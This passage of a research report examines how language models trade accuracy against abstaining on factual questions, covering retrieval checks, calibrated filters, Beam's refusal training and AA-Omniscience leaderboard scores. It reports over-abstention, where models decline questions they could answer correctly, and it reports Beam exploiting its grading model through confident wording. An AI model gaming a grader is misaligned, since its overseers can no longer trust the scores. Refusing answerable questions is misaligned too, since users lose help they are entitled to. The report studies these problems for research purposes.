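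Two findings from earlier sections limit what the theorem explains. The theorem assumes that answers follow no pattern, but a model can often infer a person's language from their city. It also concerns facts missing from the training data, while the strongest models tested on WikiProfile had encoded most of the facts they failed to recall. The share of facts that appear once in the training data does not predict how often a model will fail to recall a fact it has stored.

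### Think, search or abstain

The threshold rule treats the chance of being right as fixed, but a model can sometimes raise it by reasoning first. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and a direct answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If the model has to respond at once, it should abstain, which scores 0. If it has stored the fact and a reasoning trace would raise its chance to 80 per cent, it should reason and then answer, for an expected score of +0.2. It would miss that gain if it decided to abstain before reasoning.

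If a fact isn't in the weights and doesn't follow from other facts that are, reasoning can't make a correct answer much more likely. The model should search, or abstain if it has no search tool. It also has to reassess its chance of being right after reasoning, because a long trace can make it more confident without making it more accurate.

Knowing whether the model ever saw the fact would help in choosing between thinking and searching. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, checked this directly for Pythia 12B, an open model with public training data. For each TriviaQA question, they searched the data for documents that contained both the main names in the question and an accepted answer. Llama 3.1 8B then judged whether any of up to 100 such documents supported the answer. If none did, it also judged the ten documents whose vectors were closest to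 the question's vector.

An earlier method labelled a question unanswerable unless the model got it right every time. Kusuma and colleagues found that the training data supported an answer to 94.7 per cent of the questions labelled unanswerable this way. Using those labels to train a model to abstain would often teach it to abstain on questions whose answers its training data supported.

But a model doesn't necessarily store every fact in its training data. Some of these facts may have appeared once among Pythia's 207 billion training tokens and left no usable trace. Without search, "I don't know" would be the right response to questions about those facts. The labels also contain errors, since human annotators agreed with Llama's judgements only 82.8 per cent of the time.

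Kusuma and colleagues then built a system called RETAIN that searches the training data for each question. It fetches the ten closest passages, and a trained classifier decides whether any of them contains enough information. If none does, the system says "I don't know". Otherwise, Pythia answers from the first sufficient passage. RETAIN had an F-score of 58.6, compared with 40.1 for the best of the methods that used only the weights.

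Much of this gain came from better answers rather than better refusals, because only 594 of the 11,266 test questions lacked support in the training data. Fetching passages without any extra training raised the score from 30.8 to 40.0. Adding the classifier raised it to 46.6, and training the model to answer from a passage raised it to 58.6. The system searches the training data, so it doesn't make the model's own memory more reliable.

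The check would also take a lot of computation for a large model. Indexing Pythia's training text by vector took 240 hours on three graphics processors, and some current models are trained on more than a hundred times as much text. Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders couldn't run the check on those models.

An older approach that takes less computation uses the subject's popularity to judge whether the model is likely to know the answer. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about little-known subjects, in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. Language models of the time struggled with these questions, and larger models improved mainly on popular subjects. The researchers therefore used search only for less popular subjects, which improved accuracy and cost less than searching every time.

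Popularity is a reasonable guide to whether a model has learned anything about a subject, but the results of Cheang and colleagues suggest that it poorly predicts whether the model can recall a particular fact. A system that used popularity to decide when to search would not look up Barack Obama's birthplace, even if its model was about to output the wrong answer, Chicago.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to stop models from learning facts about named people, places and organisations. They replaced most names in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184. The resulting models could recall almost nothing without documents, so they had little memory to answer from when a search failed.

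With Wikipedia passages in the prompt, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 44.9 per cent of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 35.7 per cent for a matching model trained on ordinary text. It abstained on 19 per cent of the questions, while the matching model abstained on 11 per cent. These models are tiny and were trained on at most 20 billion tokens. A large model trained this way would lose much useful knowledge, along with the related facts that help it recall others.

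### Train the model or check its answers

If a model doesn't abstain often enough, a developer can either train it to decline or add a separate check that withholds doubtful answers. Terven and colleagues compared these options using Qwen3-14B with its reasoning turned off.

The first approach trained the model by reinforcement learning on 504 TriviaQA questions. The prompt stated a threshold, and the model had to give a short answer or reply "IDK". Four versions of the training differed in how they compared responses and in whether the penalty matched the stated threshold.

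In the second approach, the original model always proposed an answer, and a scorer estimated the chance that it was right. The simpler scorer was the original model. The researchers asked it whether the proposed answer was true, then used 500 other questions to convert its preference for "True" over "False" into a calibrated probability. The other scorer, which they call a selector, was a copy of the model with add-on weights, trained on 8,000 examples from 2,000 questions to recognise right and wrong answers. In both cases, the system showed the answer only if the estimated probability that it was right exceeded the threshold.

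The table gives average results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which the researchers hadn't used in the reinforcement learning. At threshold t, a right answer earns 1 − t points and a wrong one loses t, which is a rescaled version of Kalai and colleagues' rule.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: answers that were wrong | TriviaQA: score per 100 questions | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: answers that were wrong | NQ-Open: score per 100 questions |
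|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.12 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.86 |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.91 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.25 |
| Calibrated filter using the original model | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.42 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.08 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.25 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.20 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

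On TriviaQA, the selector let through more answers than the simple filter, and a smaller share of them were wrong. Most of the extra answers came at the stricter threshold, where the simple filter let through answers to only two of the 2,000 questions. The selector let through answers to about 21 per cent of the questions, and 11 per cent of those answers were wrong. Earlier work found that models can recognise right answers that they seldom produce, and the selector may use the same ability.

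The differences between the four reinforcement-learning versions were inconclusive, perhaps partly because the original model seldom declined to answer. If all the responses compared in training are answers, a larger penalty for mistakes lowers every score by the same amount and leaves the comparison unchanged. The model can learn from the penalty only when some of its responses are abstentions.

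On NQ-Open, the selector did better than the filter, but a system that abstained on every question would have scored higher than both. The researchers had calibrated the selector on TriviaQA, and its probability estimates didn't transfer well enough to NQ-Open.

The automatic check's strict marking makes this result look somewhat worse than it was. A review of 150 responses from both datasets found 40 correct ones that the check had marked wrong. Correcting the reviewed responses moved the selector's NQ-Open score close to zero (−0.40 per 100 questions), and the margin of error included positive values.

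### Knowledge calibration in Beam

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection trained Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, to answer factual questions only when it knows the answer. To address the shortage of refusals, Reflection taught Beam to decline questions in a stage before reinforcement learning.

Reflection generated short questions, such as which newspaperman is credited with inventing "Two-Alarm Chili", from web pages in Beam's training data. It had an earlier version of Beam answer each question 16 times at six levels of reasoning effort. For the first stage of training, refusals came from questions that this version never got right and mostly declined, while right answers came from questions it never got wrong. About two thirds of the resulting examples were refusals, and the rest were right answers.

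In the reinforcement-learning stage, a right answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. Answering therefore earns more on average than refusing when the chance of being right is above 50 per cent, as it does under Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5. If half the responses to a question are refusals and half are wrong, the average reward is 0.25, so training makes refusals more common. If the other half are right instead, the average is 0.75, and training makes answers more common. Reflection left out questions to which every response earned the same reward, because the model can't learn from them.

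Reflection had first tried five levels of reward, which rewarded confident answers more than hedged ones when they were right and penalised them more when they were wrong. Beam learned to exploit the grading model, which judged confidence from an answer's wording. Reflection then switched to three levels and counted heavily hedged answers as refusals, partly to keep Beam from learning to refuse outright when a tentative answer would be more useful.

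During training, Beam gave fewer and fewer confident wrong answers, while its accuracy on questions it was known to be able to answer stayed roughly stable. Reflection concludes that the training changed when Beam answers without adding to what it knows. It describes the result as a frontier between accuracy and abstention, where too few refusals lead to confident errors and too many make the model safe but unhelpful.

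All the questions came from Beam's training data, so Kusuma and colleagues would have called them all answerable. Reflection was teaching Beam to decline questions about facts it had seen but could not produce. This makes sense for a model that has to answer without search. Testing several levels of reasoning effort also reduces the risk of marking a fact as unknown when the model only needed to think longer. But the abstentions Beam learns depend on what it can recall now, so if later training improved its recall, as happened with the models trained by Yang and colleagues, it might keep declining questions it had become able to answer.

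### Reasoning and refusals

Training a model to reason can undo some of this caution. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include more than 35,000 questions a model shouldn't answer definitively. It compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less often on average when they should have abstained. They also did so less often in mathematics and science, the subjects developers had trained them to reason about.

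One of the two, s1.1, reasoned for up to 512 tokens in one test and up to 4,096 in another. With the longer limit, it was more accurate on answerable questions but abstained no more often, and sometimes less. The reasoning traces often contained doubt that was missing from the final answer. The researchers also tested Tülu 3, a family of open models, at successive stages of training. It became worse at abstaining after a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct responses, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading. A system prompt that described when to abstain improved abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, without making them decline many more answerable questions.

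These results are only indirect evidence about how models handle facts missing from their parameters, because many of the questions leave out information that nobody could supply from memory. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. A model could be good at detecting that a question is incomplete but bad at detecting that a fact is missing from its parameters, or the reverse.

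Beam provides more recent and more direct evidence. Before its reinforcement learning, 41 per cent of the test questions it declined at low reasoning effort became wrong answers at high effort. Afterwards, 12 per cent did. Longer reasoning therefore still made Beam less likely to abstain when it should have, but the effect was much smaller. These figures exclude refusals that became right answers, so they show the harm from longer reasoning but not the benefit.

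### Current scores on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test, shows how newer models balance knowledge and caution. Its main score is calculated by subtracting the number of wrong answers from the number of right answers, dividing by the number of questions and multiplying by 100. Refusals count as zero, so answering again raises a model's expected score only when its probability of being right is above 0.5.

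When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In October 2026 the company released version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy or were already public, adds new ones and corrects faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most models score lower on the new version, so comparing its scores with those from 2025 will tend to understate their progress.

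Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The score of 44 given earlier for GPT-6 Astra came from a previous snapshot. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, with 68 per cent of all questions right. Two newer models have since done well on accuracy, with GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in mid-November.

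The leaderboard also gives a hallucination rate, the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it did not get right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 per cent. Both results are for a high reasoning setting, so reasoning models can be very cautious about facts they don't know. But a low rate alone doesn't prove good judgement, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

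Kalai and colleagues wanted mainstream rankings to penalise mistakes, and Artificial Analysis has moved some way towards this. Its general Intelligence Index now gives a 10 per cent weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 per cent to avoiding hallucination. If the hallucination score is 100 minus the hallucination rate, a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results would gain from guessing only when it had more than about a 58 per cent chance of being right. The other 85 per cent of the index comes from other tests, mostly of coding, scientific and office tasks.

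Artificial Analysis (2026) has made a similar change to its separate Decision Index, for models that choose between fixed options. Under the new score, a right answer earns more than 50 points and a wrong one fewer, and the more confident the model is, the further its score is from 50. The index also uses ten different wordings of the "I don't know" option, so that a model can't do well just by learning to recognise one phrase.

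### The cost of declining

A refusal avoids a mistake if the model would have been wrong, but it loses a right answer if the model would have been right. On TriviaQA, when Terven and colleagues gave the original Qwen3-14B the threshold and let it choose whether to answer, it produced about 45 right and 34 wrong answers per 100 questions. The system with the selector produced about 26 right and 4 wrong, so it avoided about 30 mistakes but lost 19 right answers. That trade is worthwhile only if a mistake does more than about two thirds as much harm as a right answer does good.

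The leading models on AA-Omniscience differ on the same trade-off. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy and net score imply that it got about 68 per cent of the questions right and 22 per cent wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong, so it gave no full answer to more than a third of the questions. The table shows roughly how each model would score with heavier or lighter penalties for wrong answers.

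| Threshold | Cost of a mistake | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −130 | 18 |

Claude Fable 5.1 comes out ahead only when the penalty for a mistake is less than about half a point, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.35. Someone who will check every answer might prefer it, because a wrong answer wastes only the time spent checking it. Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice for someone who will copy the answers into a report. However, the table reuses each model's existing answers. Either model might decline more often if it were told that mistakes would be heavily penalised, and a model that adjusted well could do best in every row.

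These figures also don't show how many of the declined questions Gemini 4 Carbon could have answered correctly. Evaluators could find out by asking those questions again with an instruction to guess, like the one Epoch AI uses for SimpleQA Verified. If nearly all the guesses were wrong, users would have missed very few correct answers because of the refusals. If many were right, the model would be declining questions whose answers it can recall, and its developer could lower its threshold for answering or let it reason for longer before it declines.
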